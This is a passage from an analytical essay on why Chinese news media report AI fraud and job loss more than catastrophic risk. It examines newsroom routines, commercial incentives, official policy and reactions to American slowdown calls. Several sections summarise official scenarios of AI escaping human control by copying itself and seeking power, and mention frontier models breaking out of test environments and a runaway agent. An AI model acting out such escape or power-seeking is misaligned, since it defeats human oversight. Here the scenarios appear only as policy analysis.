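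The timing also fits this explanation poorly. According to Ipsos, people in China became more optimistic about AI between 2022 and 2025, the same years in which the police and the CAC began regularly releasing stories about face-swapping and fake content. If optimism governed the coverage, editors should have resisted these stories more. Optimism better explains the pre-ChatGPT articles that Zeng, Chan and Schäfer studied, which contained little criticism of any kind. English-language news has a similar imbalance even though the US public is much less enthusiastic about AI, so the imbalance evidently doesn't require an optimistic public.

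Defenders of the explanation can reasonably reply that a story of progress has room for some kinds of harm but not others. A developing country expects new technology to cause problems and treats fixing them as part of development. It can respond to deepfakes, for example, with labels and detection software. Even mass unemployment can fit the story, as the official memory of the 1990s shows. Qian quotes the economist Nie Huihua, who compared the reforms of 1998 to major surgery without which the patient would have died. An editor can likewise present jobs lost to AI as pain that the country will recover from, but can't present extinction that way because no recovery would be possible.

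The fear of falling behind also helps explain why Chinese media cover job loss more than catastrophic risk. Readers with this fear want to know which jobs will go and what to learn. The article in which Andrew Yao advised scientists to work in teams with AI gives them practical advice, while a warning that AI may destroy humanity does not. Old North Whale Review notes that people in China turn fear of AI into courses for anxious office workers, and asks why AI never sets off a deeper fear than unemployment. Part of the answer may be that fear of extinction can't be used to sell courses. But the fear of falling behind has little to do with fraud, so it explains only part of the pattern.

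The reply saves the explanation by making the choice of stories depend on whether a harm can be fixed, but the explanation from public order also predicts that officials will publicise dangers with a remedy. That rule also makes the wrong prediction about driverless cars. Engineers can usually fix the defect behind a crash, so believers in progress should be happy to publicise crashes. But after crashes attracted a lot of attention online, censors removed posts about them, the New York Times reports. The deletions look more like protection for a favoured industry, as does state media's comparison of worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites. The censors removed online posts, though, and the rules for newspapers may differ.

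A simpler reason for some Chinese engineers to ignore catastrophe is that they think it is a long way off. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese companies have less computing power and are progressing more slowly than American ones, so they expect AI to start rapidly improving itself much later. Policymakers seem to agree, and concentrate on supply chains and on getting the technology into use. Some engineers at top Chinese laboratories consider the apocalypse a "first-world problem", according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). This belief gives a reason to treat the two kinds of story differently, because fraud is happening now. But someone who expects no good from AI could make the same forecast, so the belief doesn't depend on seeing AI as national progress. The researchers Mint spoke to said that they trailed the American laboratories by months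 or more. If catastrophe seems distant only because Chinese models are behind, Chinese coverage of it should increase as they catch up.

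## The explanation from newsroom routine and the market for readers

Newsroom routine could lead Chinese newspapers to print this mix of stories even without fear, instructions or faith in progress. A reporter on a deadline needs a recent event and someone who will talk about it. A police notice about a cloned-voice scam is therefore easier to report than a prediction that AI may escape human control, which provides neither. This explanation has an advantage over the others because it would also apply in other countries, and English-language news does have a similar imbalance.

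### What 18 journalists said about their work

*Navigating the AI Hype* (Kuai, 2025) is the main source on how Chinese newsrooms handle the subject. Kuai, who also worked on the study of 23 investigations, interviewed 18 Chinese journalists for 40 to 90 minutes each between February and September 2024. She left their names and employers out of the paper.

The journalists told her that their AI coverage mostly followed events, such as summits, product launches, cases of misuse and new regulations. Unlike some self-media accounts, they seldom treated AI as a subject in its own right. Companies and government bodies schedule most of these events, and the police often announce the cases of misuse. Loss of control has no similar schedule of events, so it usually gets into the news when a famous scientist speaks at a conference or something goes wrong at a laboratory. Guancha, for example, picked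 up Zeng Yi's remark about extinction from the World Peace Forum. In April 2026 Zeng and another Chinese academic, Xue Lan, joined a panel on existential risk hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders, and Duff found that several Chinese sites carried a prominent commentary about the panel.

One interviewee, a reporter at a local branch of a national news agency, was assigned a service piece on telling real videos from AI-generated ones. The reporter interviewed local police and representatives of technology companies about the technical signs to look for. The reporter also told Kuai that the agency's reports focused more on the benefits of AI because it was a new productive force. Someone who admires AI can still warn readers about deepfakes, because the warning helps them live with the technology.

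Warnings about the more distant future were harder to report. A journalist in the new-media section of a national broadcaster described forums where some experts said AI was far from human cognition and not yet a threat, while others wanted safety rules immediately. The journalist couldn't tell who was right, and said the newsroom might leave out some of these views, especially any that seemed "overly radical or potentially false".

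It is sensible to be wary of claims that can't be checked. A reporter can check a rumour about a factory fire, but nobody can verify today whether people will control AI in 2040. A reporter can still easily verify that a respected scientist doubts it, and other newsrooms might have made the disagreement between experts their story. The rule probably also disadvantages experts who warn about AI, since editors will seldom consider "AI is not yet a threat" radical.

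Journalists also told Kuai that criticism should be constructive. A business reporter at a provincial television station said that scholars who worry about AI can also propose solutions. Fraud stories meet this standard easily because the police always have advice. An article on catastrophic risk can meet it if the scientist quoted recommends independent testing or an international agreement. A scientist who says that nobody knows what to do will be harder to quote.

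These habits are partly political. Kuai's interviewees described reporting on AI as one of their political assignments, and a journalist at a municipal newspaper said that the news media don't lie but tell the truth selectively, in the interest of the country. *The Great Journalistic Wall in China* (Kuai, 2025), a conference paper also based on 18 interviews from those months, describes newsroom software that filters out sensitive words and images. Journalists liked it because it lowered the risk of mistakes. One asked who would be held accountable for mistakes, "especially political mistakes", if no human checked the work. A journalist who calls a warning too radical may be applying a professional standard, a political one, or a political one that has come to feel professional. We can't tell which from the interviews.

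Time and commercial pressure also constrain journalists. A reporter at a private technology site said that journalists get less and less time for each article and have to keep producing new ones. If they publish something negative about a company, its public relations team calls at once to get the story withdrawn. Some outlets have also taken investment from the technology companies they cover, and this reporter would ask a supervisor before using inside information about a big one. Investigations of platforms may be politically safe, but they can still cost an outlet money and bring days of complaints. Stories about fraudsters avoid this pressure because fraudsters have no public relations teams.

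Fifteen of the 18 journalists worked for national, provincial or municipal outlets. Of the other three, one worked for the private technology site, one worked for a private finance magazine, and one was a freelancer. The study therefore provides little evidence about commercial media, where most of the known coverage of superintelligence has appeared. Only two of the 18 mainly covered technology.

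None of the 16 questions on Kuai's list mentioned catastrophe either, so the interviews don't show that journalists refuse to cover it. A legal reporter at national television did say that unchecked AI development could have serious and unpredictable consequences. Most interviewees meant chatbots and image generators when they talked about AI, and one newspaper reporter complained that most of what these tools wrote read "like bullshit". Journalists who think so little of AI won't propose many articles about superintelligence. But the interviews took place before DeepSeek's breakthrough and the rush to install AI agents, so their opinion may have changed.

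### Why fraud and jobs make good copy

Journalism scholars use the term "news values" for the qualities that make editors choose one event over another. One of the most important is proximity, which can mean physical closeness or how easily readers can imagine themselves in the story. The grandmother in Minhou was close to readers in Fuzhou in both senses, because they live nearby and have grandchildren who phone them. Her story also included a sum of money, so readers could see at a glance how much was at stake, and advice they could use that evening.

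Stories about lost jobs often have no single victim, but readers can imagine losing their own. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* cites a survey of more than 3,000 Chinese internet users by Tencent's research institute, in which nearly 80% worried that AI would devalue their professional skills. Younger respondents were more anxious about work than older ones. One Chinese software developer played on this worry with colleague.skill, a joke program that promises to "distill" co-workers so that they remain useful after AI has replaced them.

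Human extinction makes a poor news story by the same measures. It would kill everyone, but there are no victims yet for reporters to interview or photograph. It also has no date, and readers can't do anything about it that day.

An invented story shows how well the usual elements of news attract readers. In March 2025 an article on a Chinese platform reported that the country's first lawsuit over an AI misdiagnosis had opened at the Haidian district court in Beijing. According to the article, a Ms Zhang had gone to hospital with chest pain, a doctor had relied on an AI system to diagnose her, and she had died of a heart attack the next day. Readers immediately began a heated discussion. 科技日报 reported that a television programme then checked with the court, which had no record of such a case. Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, explained that AI can easily write an article with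 all the elements of news (a time, a place, people and an event) and fill in the details by itself. People invent such details because readers respond to them, though most fake articles presumably go unnoticed.

Weak survey evidence also suggests that Chinese readers see crime as the greatest threat from AI. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compares Germany and China, reports that Chinese respondents gave misuse by criminals a risk score of 100% and AI surpassing human intelligence only 40%. A score of 100% means that every respondent chose the top of the scale, which suggests that very few people answered the question. Respondents may also fear AI crime because they have read so much about it, in which case news coverage created the demand for more such stories.

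Some news values, however, favour stories about catastrophic risk. Editors also like big events, bad news and famous people, and a Nobel laureate's warning that AI could kill everyone has all of these. Anyone who uses news values to explain the shortage of such stories has to say why proximity and usefulness should outweigh scale. For a local evening paper they probably do, because its readers can get warnings about extinction elsewhere, but not news about the bank in Minhou.

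### Earning money from fear

Self-media have a more direct interest in what frightens people, because some of them sell a remedy. Sixth Tone's *In China, a Rush to Learn AI Online* collected advertising slogans for AI courses after ChatGPT launched, such as "If you don't learn, others will make money instead" and "Opportunities disappear in just three months". The shopping platform Taobao listed more than 4,000 products under "AI classes". On Douyin, training materials cost between 99 and 999 yuan. A seller known as Captain Wang charged 999 yuan for 58 episodes and took in 2.5 million yuan in one month, which would mean about 2,500 buyers.

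Asterisk illustrates the fear of missing the "last bus" with a figure of over 250,000 people who paid for AI courses in 2023, but this seems to describe the sales of a single influencer, Li Yizhou. Global Times' *Netizens angry after paying for low-quality online courses* (2024) cites an estimate by the analytics company Feigua Data that Li sold about 250,000 sets of courses that year for some 50 million yuan. TechNode (2024) gives a more cautious "over 200,000 copies" of his 40-lesson series, at 199 yuan each. The revenue estimate doesn't confirm the higher number, because it may simply be 250,000 multiplied by the price, which gives 49.75 million yuan. If either sales figure is roughly right, the whole market was larger, since The Paper reported that another course, at 99 yuan, sold more than 20,000 copies in one day.

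Li's critics accused him of manufacturing anxiety. One popular Weibo user summed up his message as "If you don't learn AI today, AI will kill you tomorrow." In the market for AI courses, this threat means losing one's job to somebody who took the course. In February 2024, after complaints about quality and exaggerated advertising, WeChat suspended his account and Douyin removed his classes. The state-owned Guangming Daily called for closer monitoring and for calm about AI. One of Li's students told Sixth Tone that Li had made money from people's fear, but that many of them would otherwise never have noticed these tools.

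A reporter for 海峡都市报, a metropolitan paper in Fujian, looked at how sellers of AI courses recruit. The reporter bought a tutorial on OpenAI's video generator Sora for 0.1 yuan and was then added to a chat group that advertised more expensive products. Anyone could become a "partner" for 16,000 yuan, and members could earn commissions of up to 50% by bringing in others, which gave them a reason to frighten their friends. In one video, an instructor told students that many people had failed to make money from AI, but those who taught others to write prompts had succeeded. The instructor said students should exploit the same information gap with Sora.

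Other self-media sell their readers nothing and simply collect attention. The false report that an elderly fruit seller in Jinan faced a huge fine came from a media company in Changsha, about a thousand kilometres away. Sixth Tone reported that the company had used AI to write it for clicks and revenue. Many readers were outraged, but the Jinan authorities found no such case. Police from the two cities traced the post together, and two of the company's employees spent three days in detention.

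The Changsha company used AI to make up a story about a harsh official and a poor old woman. The case became a story about the danger of AI in June 2025, when a reporting centre attached to the internet regulator and the China Association for Science and Technology put it on a list of typical AI rumours. MLex's *China unveils typical cases of cross-agency efforts to combat AI-generated rumors* (2025) summarises the list. The news about the fake therefore came from the authorities, although the market had produced the fake itself.

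Similar businesses are much bigger. In Shanghai, two people used AI to produce false articles about car makers and published 700,000 posts through thousands of accounts, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Targets Chinese Car Companies, Leading to Arrests* (2026). In a separate case in Yantai, police concluded that the people behind a flood of alarming posts wanted the money platforms pay for traffic, though car companies had suspected competitors or blackmailers, as 王 reported in April 2026. Platforms have begun to change these incentives. In March 2026 WeChat banned accounts from publishing AI-written posts in bulk without meaningful human input, according to City News Service.

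Professional standards don't restrain these fabricators, so their choice of topics shows what they expect people to click on. In the known cases, they wrote about a bullied fruit seller, a burning industrial zone, a ban on food delivery and defective cars, and none wrote about the end of humanity. But the police only catch people who invent facts, and someone can write an alarming essay about superintelligence without inventing any. Writers who make money from such essays would be missing from these cases, however many there were.

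### Doom has readers too

Stories about catastrophic AI risk do have readers in China. The WeChat accounts AI Era and Synced each have millions of followers and cover superintelligence eagerly. AI Era published a summary of "AI 2027" within about a day of its release, under a headline saying that the doomsday timeline had arrived and that humans would become "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. It evidently doesn't expect the subject to bore its readers.

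Old North Whale Review, however, claims that Geoffrey Hinton's warnings have rarely led to serious conversation in China, among the public or in the industry. Both observations could be true. Readers may click on a doomsday headline for the thrill and then go back to worrying about work. Advertisers pay for the click either way, but a course seller needs readers who stay worried and believe that a course will help.

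No published Chinese data seem to compare the traffic or revenue from the two kinds of story. Duff estimated that the two most popular essays each had over a million readers, which shows that catastrophe can attract an audience, but he didn't collect figures for fraud or jobs. A hashtag about Li Yizhou's business got 3.3 million views on Weibo, but hashtag views don't measure how many people read a story. A fair test would compare the readership of each article with the average for its account, using accounts that publish on all these subjects. Researchers would need the accounts or the platform to share data, because WeChat doesn't show exact view counts above 100,000.

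Even good traffic data wouldn't settle what an editor should print, because some stories take more work than others. Suppose a reporter can turn a police notice about fraud into an article in two hours and it gets 20,000 readers, while an original article on loss of control takes 12 hours and gets 60,000. The fraud story brings in 10,000 readers per hour of work and the other only 5,000, so a busy local newsroom would choose the fraud story. For an account like AI Era, whose followers want to know about the next model, catastrophic risk takes less work to cover, because American writers have already written the long essay and its staff can summarise it in a few hours.

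If outlets choose stories to suit their readers, we should therefore expect them to cover different AI risks for different audiences rather than ignore catastrophe altogether. Local evening papers would report fraud, outlets for office workers would cover jobs and courses, and those for engineers and investors would discuss superintelligence. This agrees fairly well with what is known about who covers what, and it would also explain why two people in the same city can have quite different ideas of what Chinese media say about AI. But commercial motives explain the cuts to the American essays less well, since Wall Street News would hardly have lost many readers by keeping one paragraph about the party.

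The central party press is harder to explain. Its income depends less on readers, so it could print warnings that few people wanted, yet it published almost nothing about the four essays. Newsroom routine may explain this better than the market does, since newsrooms routinely cover official announcements and accidents, and an American's essay is neither. Science and Technology Daily did report on OpenAI's runaway agent, which was an accident.

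## Loss of control in official policy, and the rejection of American extinction warnings

The central party press may have ignored the four American essays partly because the Chinese state discusses loss of control in its own documents. The opposing view is that officials and scientists have thought about the danger for years, so anyone who judges China by its newspapers will wrongly conclude that nobody there is worried.

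### A scenario in a government framework

The best evidence for this view is the AI Safety Governance Framework. The CAC guided the project, and two bodies under it published the framework: TC260, which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and the national computer emergency response centre. The first version, from September 2024, says it can't be ruled out that a future AI will obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. Such an AI might compete with humans for control, according to the summary in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a September 2026 Reuters report carried by CNA.

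A year later, version 2.0 made the scenario more alarming by adding that an AI's intelligence might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" before it acquired resources, copied itself and sought power. Regulators can tighten their tests as an AI gradually improves, but after a sudden leap they might learn about its new abilities only when it used them. Version 2.0 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development.

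*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the proposed remedies, which are to leave the final decision to people at critical stages and to have "circuit breakers and one-click control" available in extreme situations. Such a switch would help with an agent misbehaving on one company's servers, but it would be much less useful against an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere, which is the case the drafters describe.

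Version 2.0 also covers terrorists who might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and suggests keeping such knowledge out of the training data. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote a Chinese explainer of the document, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of its most important changes and thought it had made "existential risks" a matter for policy. The discussion of jobs is also fuller, and predicts that demand for traditional labour will fall significantly. Version 2.0 lists nearly thirty risks, so it has room for both everyday harm and catastrophe, whereas a newspaper editor with limited front-page space might have to choose between them.

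Sheehan and Singer think the Framework's main audience is domestic, although it isn't binding and both versions came with an official English translation, which could suggest that it is mainly for show. TC260 and the response centre released version 2.0 during China's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the United Nations General Assembly the following week. The first version also quickly led to a plan for new Chinese standards. The domestic audience Sheehan and Singer have in mind is standards bodies, ministries and AI developers. This fits the opposing view well, because the officials took the scenario seriously enough to plan for it and addressed the plan to people who might have to carry it out, rather than to newspaper readers.

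### Control by humans, or by the party

Xi Jinping has addressed loss of control too. In July 2026 he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a different edit of the Reuters report. He also asked the authorities to pay close attention to both intrinsic and derivative risks, which presumably means risks from the technology itself and from its effects on society.

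Xi's phrase is less ambiguous than the older official demand for "controllable" AI, because "human control" can only contrast with control by machines. It does not specify which humans, though Sheehan and Singer write of the risk that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". The party works hard to supervise editors, platforms and delivery riders, so it has its own reason to worry about AI that nobody can supervise.

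But in that sentence Xi sets a goal without explaining how AI might escape control or what would happen if it did. Someone who heard it on the evening news could easily find it reassuring.

In September 2026, state security minister Chen Yixin wrote more specifically about a different danger. In an article for a government outlet, he warned that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for strengthening AI security across the board. He seems to be worried about foreigners using these models to attack Chinese networks, which could happen even if the models work exactly as their users intend. 世界新聞網, a Chinese-language news site in the United States, linked to another report with a headline about China's state security minister warning that AI might threaten Communist Party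 rule. Chen's article is good evidence that the security services take powerful AI seriously, but weak evidence that they fear losing control of it.

On 1 September, CAC official Wang Lihong came closer to that fear, asking for particular vigilance over frontier models that break out of their test environments and attack real systems.

### The scientists

Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao have both warned publicly of human extinction. Others say similar things in milder words. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes three who are less well known abroad.

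Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. In 2015 he wrote hopefully about a "superbrain" that might surpass the human brain and improve itself, but admitted that people couldn't yet know whether they would meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing models larger than GPT-4. By 2025 he preferred faster work on defences, saying that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. Logogram points out that his own academy hasn't produced much research on such defences.

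Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should improve as fast as capability. His laboratory does some of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

The third scientist, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, helped to found AI research in China. In a speech in 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when these became about as intelligent as humans. Instead, he said, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about how hard it is to make neural networks behave reliably, and he considered deepfake fraud a significant danger already. Against deliberate misuse he recommended laws and "public opinion supervision", the party's term for the critical journalism it permits. Zhang thus used the vocabulary of loss of control and arrived at fraud. (He is also chief scientist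 of a company that sells security for AI systems, so he has some interest in the subject.)

Most of these remarks were made in Chinese on Chinese platforms, often to exclusively Chinese audiences, and weren't promoted abroad. Logogram reasonably concludes that they aren't a performance for foreigners. It also claims these scientists are among the most prominent voices on how AI will affect society for Chinese laypeople with a moderate interest in the technology. That may be right, but Logogram gives no audience figures, and people with a moderate interest in AI aren't the typical readers of a Fuzhou evening paper.

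### An institute with a foreign audience

In February 2025, some of the scientists and policy experts who worry about catastrophe launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and other countries. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

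They trace it to a small group of scientists who became concerned in the late 2010s. The subject gained respectability in 2023, when Chinese representatives attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and senior Chinese figures signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. CnAISDA's leading members include Yao, Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

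CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions and doesn't appear to be designed to test Chinese models itself. Some of its members test models for answers that the government thinks would damage the country's image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals, so the same laboratories cover both the political and the catastrophic sense of anquan.

Singer and colleagues think that CnAISDA mainly represents China in conversations with foreigners, and that the government supports it largely to gain a part in global governance. Its names are consistent with this, since the English one puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese one, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development first and describes a research network rather than an association. The founders also launched it in Paris, alongside an international summit.

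Four months later, Singer and colleagues wrote that little had yet appeared in public about CnAISDA. They meant reporting in general, not only in Chinese newspapers, but a Chinese reporter would have had trouble finding a story because CnAISDA can't ban a model or fine a company, and its most important meetings take place abroad. Most newspaper readers have probably never heard of it, although it is a respected body devoted to catastrophic AI risk.

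### What companies have to test

Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks foreigners read too much into such developments, and in *How China Sees AI Safety* he describes an "imagined convergence" between China and the West. His main example is a pledge on AI anquan that 17 Chinese technology companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. They promised to test their models, and Scott Singer saw in the pledge a "surprising consensus" with American developers on safeguards against catastrophe.

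Colville compares the pledge with standards that the CAC released three months later, with input from ten of the companies that had signed the pledge. Under the standards, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The questions cover 31 "main safety and security risks", with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. A body that helped to draft the standards also helped to write a set of sample questions. These treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible risk to national security.

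Colville then asked three approved chatbots, in English, for exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen recommended some, but also promoted government projects. These answers were safe by the Chinese standard. He adds that some Western lists of catastrophic AI risks include authoritarian governments using AI to manipulate information, so some of what China calls AI safety would count as part of the danger on those lists.

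This is strong evidence of what companies must do before releasing a chatbot, but weaker evidence of what officials fear, because a government can censor answers about Taiwan and also worry about self-replicating AI. Colville's article also seems to have come out shortly before version 2.0 of the Framework, so it doesn't cover the more alarming scenario or the proposed circuit breakers.

Sheehan and Singer accept much of Colville's point. They write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect this to change. They see the Framework as an attempt to look ahead to larger dangers alongside content control. They judge that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk, in both rhetoric and practice. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Colville looks at compulsory rules, and Sheehan and Singer also look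 at advisory documents that may become compulsory later.

Whether a policy is compulsory or advisory greatly affects how much news it produces. Parts of the first Framework became binding within a year, including standards on labelling AI-generated content. Once the labelling rules took effect, the CAC could punish thousands of accounts for breaking them and announce the total. Nobody can yet break a rule against an unexpected leap in intelligence, so the passages on loss of control have produced no offenders, fines or figures to announce. Newspapers would therefore report mostly on unlabelled videos even if officials were just as worried about loss of control.

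China has also shown that it will slow AI down when officials want it to. CNA notes that companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. But those rules belonged to the system of content control that Colville describes. There is no comparable delay caused by officials' fear that a Chinese model might escape.

### Who profits from a warning

The opposing view explains where Chinese discussion of catastrophe takes place, and geopolitics may explain how Chinese media respond when the warnings come from America. Chinese commentators often see these as a strategy by American companies or the American government to keep control of the technology, which gives editors a reason to ignore or attack the warnings.

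Dong Ting's essay *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), which a Tsinghua website republished from China Daily, makes the most careful case for reading warnings in this way. Dong contrasts AI with older dangers such as nuclear weapons, whose blast and radiation scientists can measure. Dong argues that nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the greatest risk of AI is unemployment, discrimination or a superintelligent takeover, so whoever gets others to accept a definition of the risk also gains influence over the rules.

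Dong argues that the American emphasis on "existential risks" from the most advanced models presents American companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe emphasises ethics and trustworthiness, which suits its experience in regulating data. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance. Companies likewise choose safety tests on which they perform well.

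The argument applies to Beijing as well as to Washington. It explains why people choose the warnings they do, but it can't show that any of the warnings is false, because a warning that serves someone's interests may still be true. Dong accepts this and writes that safeguards remain essential however people define the risk, but advises the public to develop "risk immunity" and not to be "paralyzed by doomsday prophecies". An editor could take that advice as a reason to treat extinction warnings as lobbying.

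Anthropic gave such editors plenty of material in 2026. On 14 May it published a policy paper urging Washington to take tougher measures against Chinese AI. Science and Technology Daily responded with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). In June the company called for a slowdown or temporary pause in the development of the most advanced models. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from a centre at Fudan University, noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars. Both pieces are in English. A piece for domestic readers followed on 30 August, when Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a WeChat account affiliated with China Central Television, asked how a company convinced that it was saving humanity had come to stand for "overreach, surveillance,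 and hegemony". It mentioned an official Chinese warning that Anthropic's programming tool sent users' location and identity data abroad without their consent.

### The reaction to Amodei in September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay that called on the industry to slow down because safeguards couldn't keep up. He also wanted Washington to stop sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machinery to China, and to clamp down on smugglers and on the remote use of data centres abroad (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wanted democratic countries to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead. His Chinese critics could therefore point to a geopolitical motive that he had stated himself.

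The next day the Global Times called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and keep China out of global governance. On 14 September China Daily described the appeals by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the three companies' plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

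Readers could accept either paper's argument without believing that AI is harmless. The Global Times predicted that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", according to the syndicated report in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. It attacked the Anthropic CEO's proposed remedy while using the risk he feared to support its own argument.

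English editorials are written for foreigners, but the Global Times also published its comment in Chinese. Zaobao's *《环球时报》指Anthropic吁放缓AI发展是“冷战剧本”* quotes a sentence on 技术失控危机 (a crisis of technology out of control), which the Global Times describes as a problem that all of humanity faces together. Chinese readers of the nationalist tabloid could therefore learn from its attack on Amodei that AI might get out of control.

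The foreign ministry's response is harder to interpret. In the English version, spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. This sounds like a dismissal of people who fear AI, and Thorbecke took it that way. But the Chinese wording in 聯合新聞網, which quotes The Paper, is 散播各种威胁叙事, or "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". Guo was answering a Reuters question about Musk and others, who had called for a slowdown and said that China's strength in AI could be a national security risk. The "threat" in his answer may well have been China rather than AI. If so, the Chinese government rejected the claim that China is dangerous and took no position on extinction.

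Two other domestic articles from the same day support the same conclusion. Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Global Times, wrote a column that Phoenix's news site (2026) carried under the title *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*. He accused Amodei of wanting to turn the slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI and of having dark motives that don't belong in science. But he believed Amodei sincerely wanted to reduce the risk, and he described the risk of losing control as imminent. He mentioned acquaintances who had installed the agent OpenClaw on a separate computer because they were afraid it would steal their bank passwords. Hu seemed to think this danger was mainly an American problem, growing in the laboratories of Anthropic and OpenAI, and he dismissed as nonsense the claim that Chinese open models were more likely to escape control.

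Guancha's article, *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), told readers a good deal about the danger of AI while blaming the Americans. It complained that Americans always bring China into their argument about whether to slow AI development, but it also explained Amodei's three steps: outside safety evaluations, common standards among companies in democracies, and coordination between governments with different political systems. It also relayed a Reuters commentary suggesting that AI might already have begun to get out of control.

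These few articles can't show how much Chinese media wrote about loss of control that September, but they suggest that suspicion of America affects how Chinese writers present the danger more than whether they mention it. That suspicion may even have led to more mentions, because a newspaper that denounces a plan to slow AI down has to tell readers why somebody proposed it.

Geopolitics has some further problems as an explanation for the shortage of catastrophe stories. The American government rejected Amodei's appeal. Donald Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns and said he wanted to stay ahead of China, and Guancha reported his opposition. Extinction warnings are hard to regard as an American national strategy when the American president rejects them, though this objection doesn't apply to the chip restrictions that Amodei asked for.

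Chinese writers have also treated such warnings more kindly. The coverage of Western essays that Duff collected up to early 2026 was mostly sympathetic, and some editors cut the passages about China. Editors who wanted to expose the warnings as an anti-Chinese plot would have kept those passages. Most of these editors worked for technology and finance outlets, whereas the harshest attacks in September came from state newspapers, so the difference in tone may reflect who was writing. Amodei's call to restrict chips as part of a slowdown may also have changed the tone.

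Distrust of Americans also can't explain why Chinese media give so little space to warnings from Chinese scientists such as Zeng Yi, whom editors could quote instead of Amodei.

### A shared sentence in Shenzhen

Within two weeks of the quarrel, the two governments agreed to talk. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are otherwise almost identical. In both, the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

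In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters in September that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. Talks on testing would be a natural place for that agreement to show.

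Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He made this appeal two months after state newspapers had denounced an American for wanting to slow AI down. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA ‘sob controle humano’* reports that Trump told a regional summit in the same city that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

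The firmest result was narrower. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. That is a promise not to hand certain decisions to machines, and it wouldn't stop a machine from taking them. But Xi's remark put human control of AI into a Xinhua summit report, which is about as prominent as news gets in China. Readers learned from the quoted sentence that their leader wants AI to stay under human control, but not that some Chinese scientists doubt it will.

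## Evidence that separates the explanations

Nearly all the explanations predict that Chinese newspapers will print many stories about AI fraud, so those stories can't help us choose between them. Coverage of job losses and car crashes is more useful because the explanations make different predictions about it. A simpler possibility is that everyday harms draw attention away from catastrophic risk, whatever editors and officials intend. If so, frequent police notices about voice-cloning scams could by themselves reduce the number of stories about extinction.

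### Limited attention

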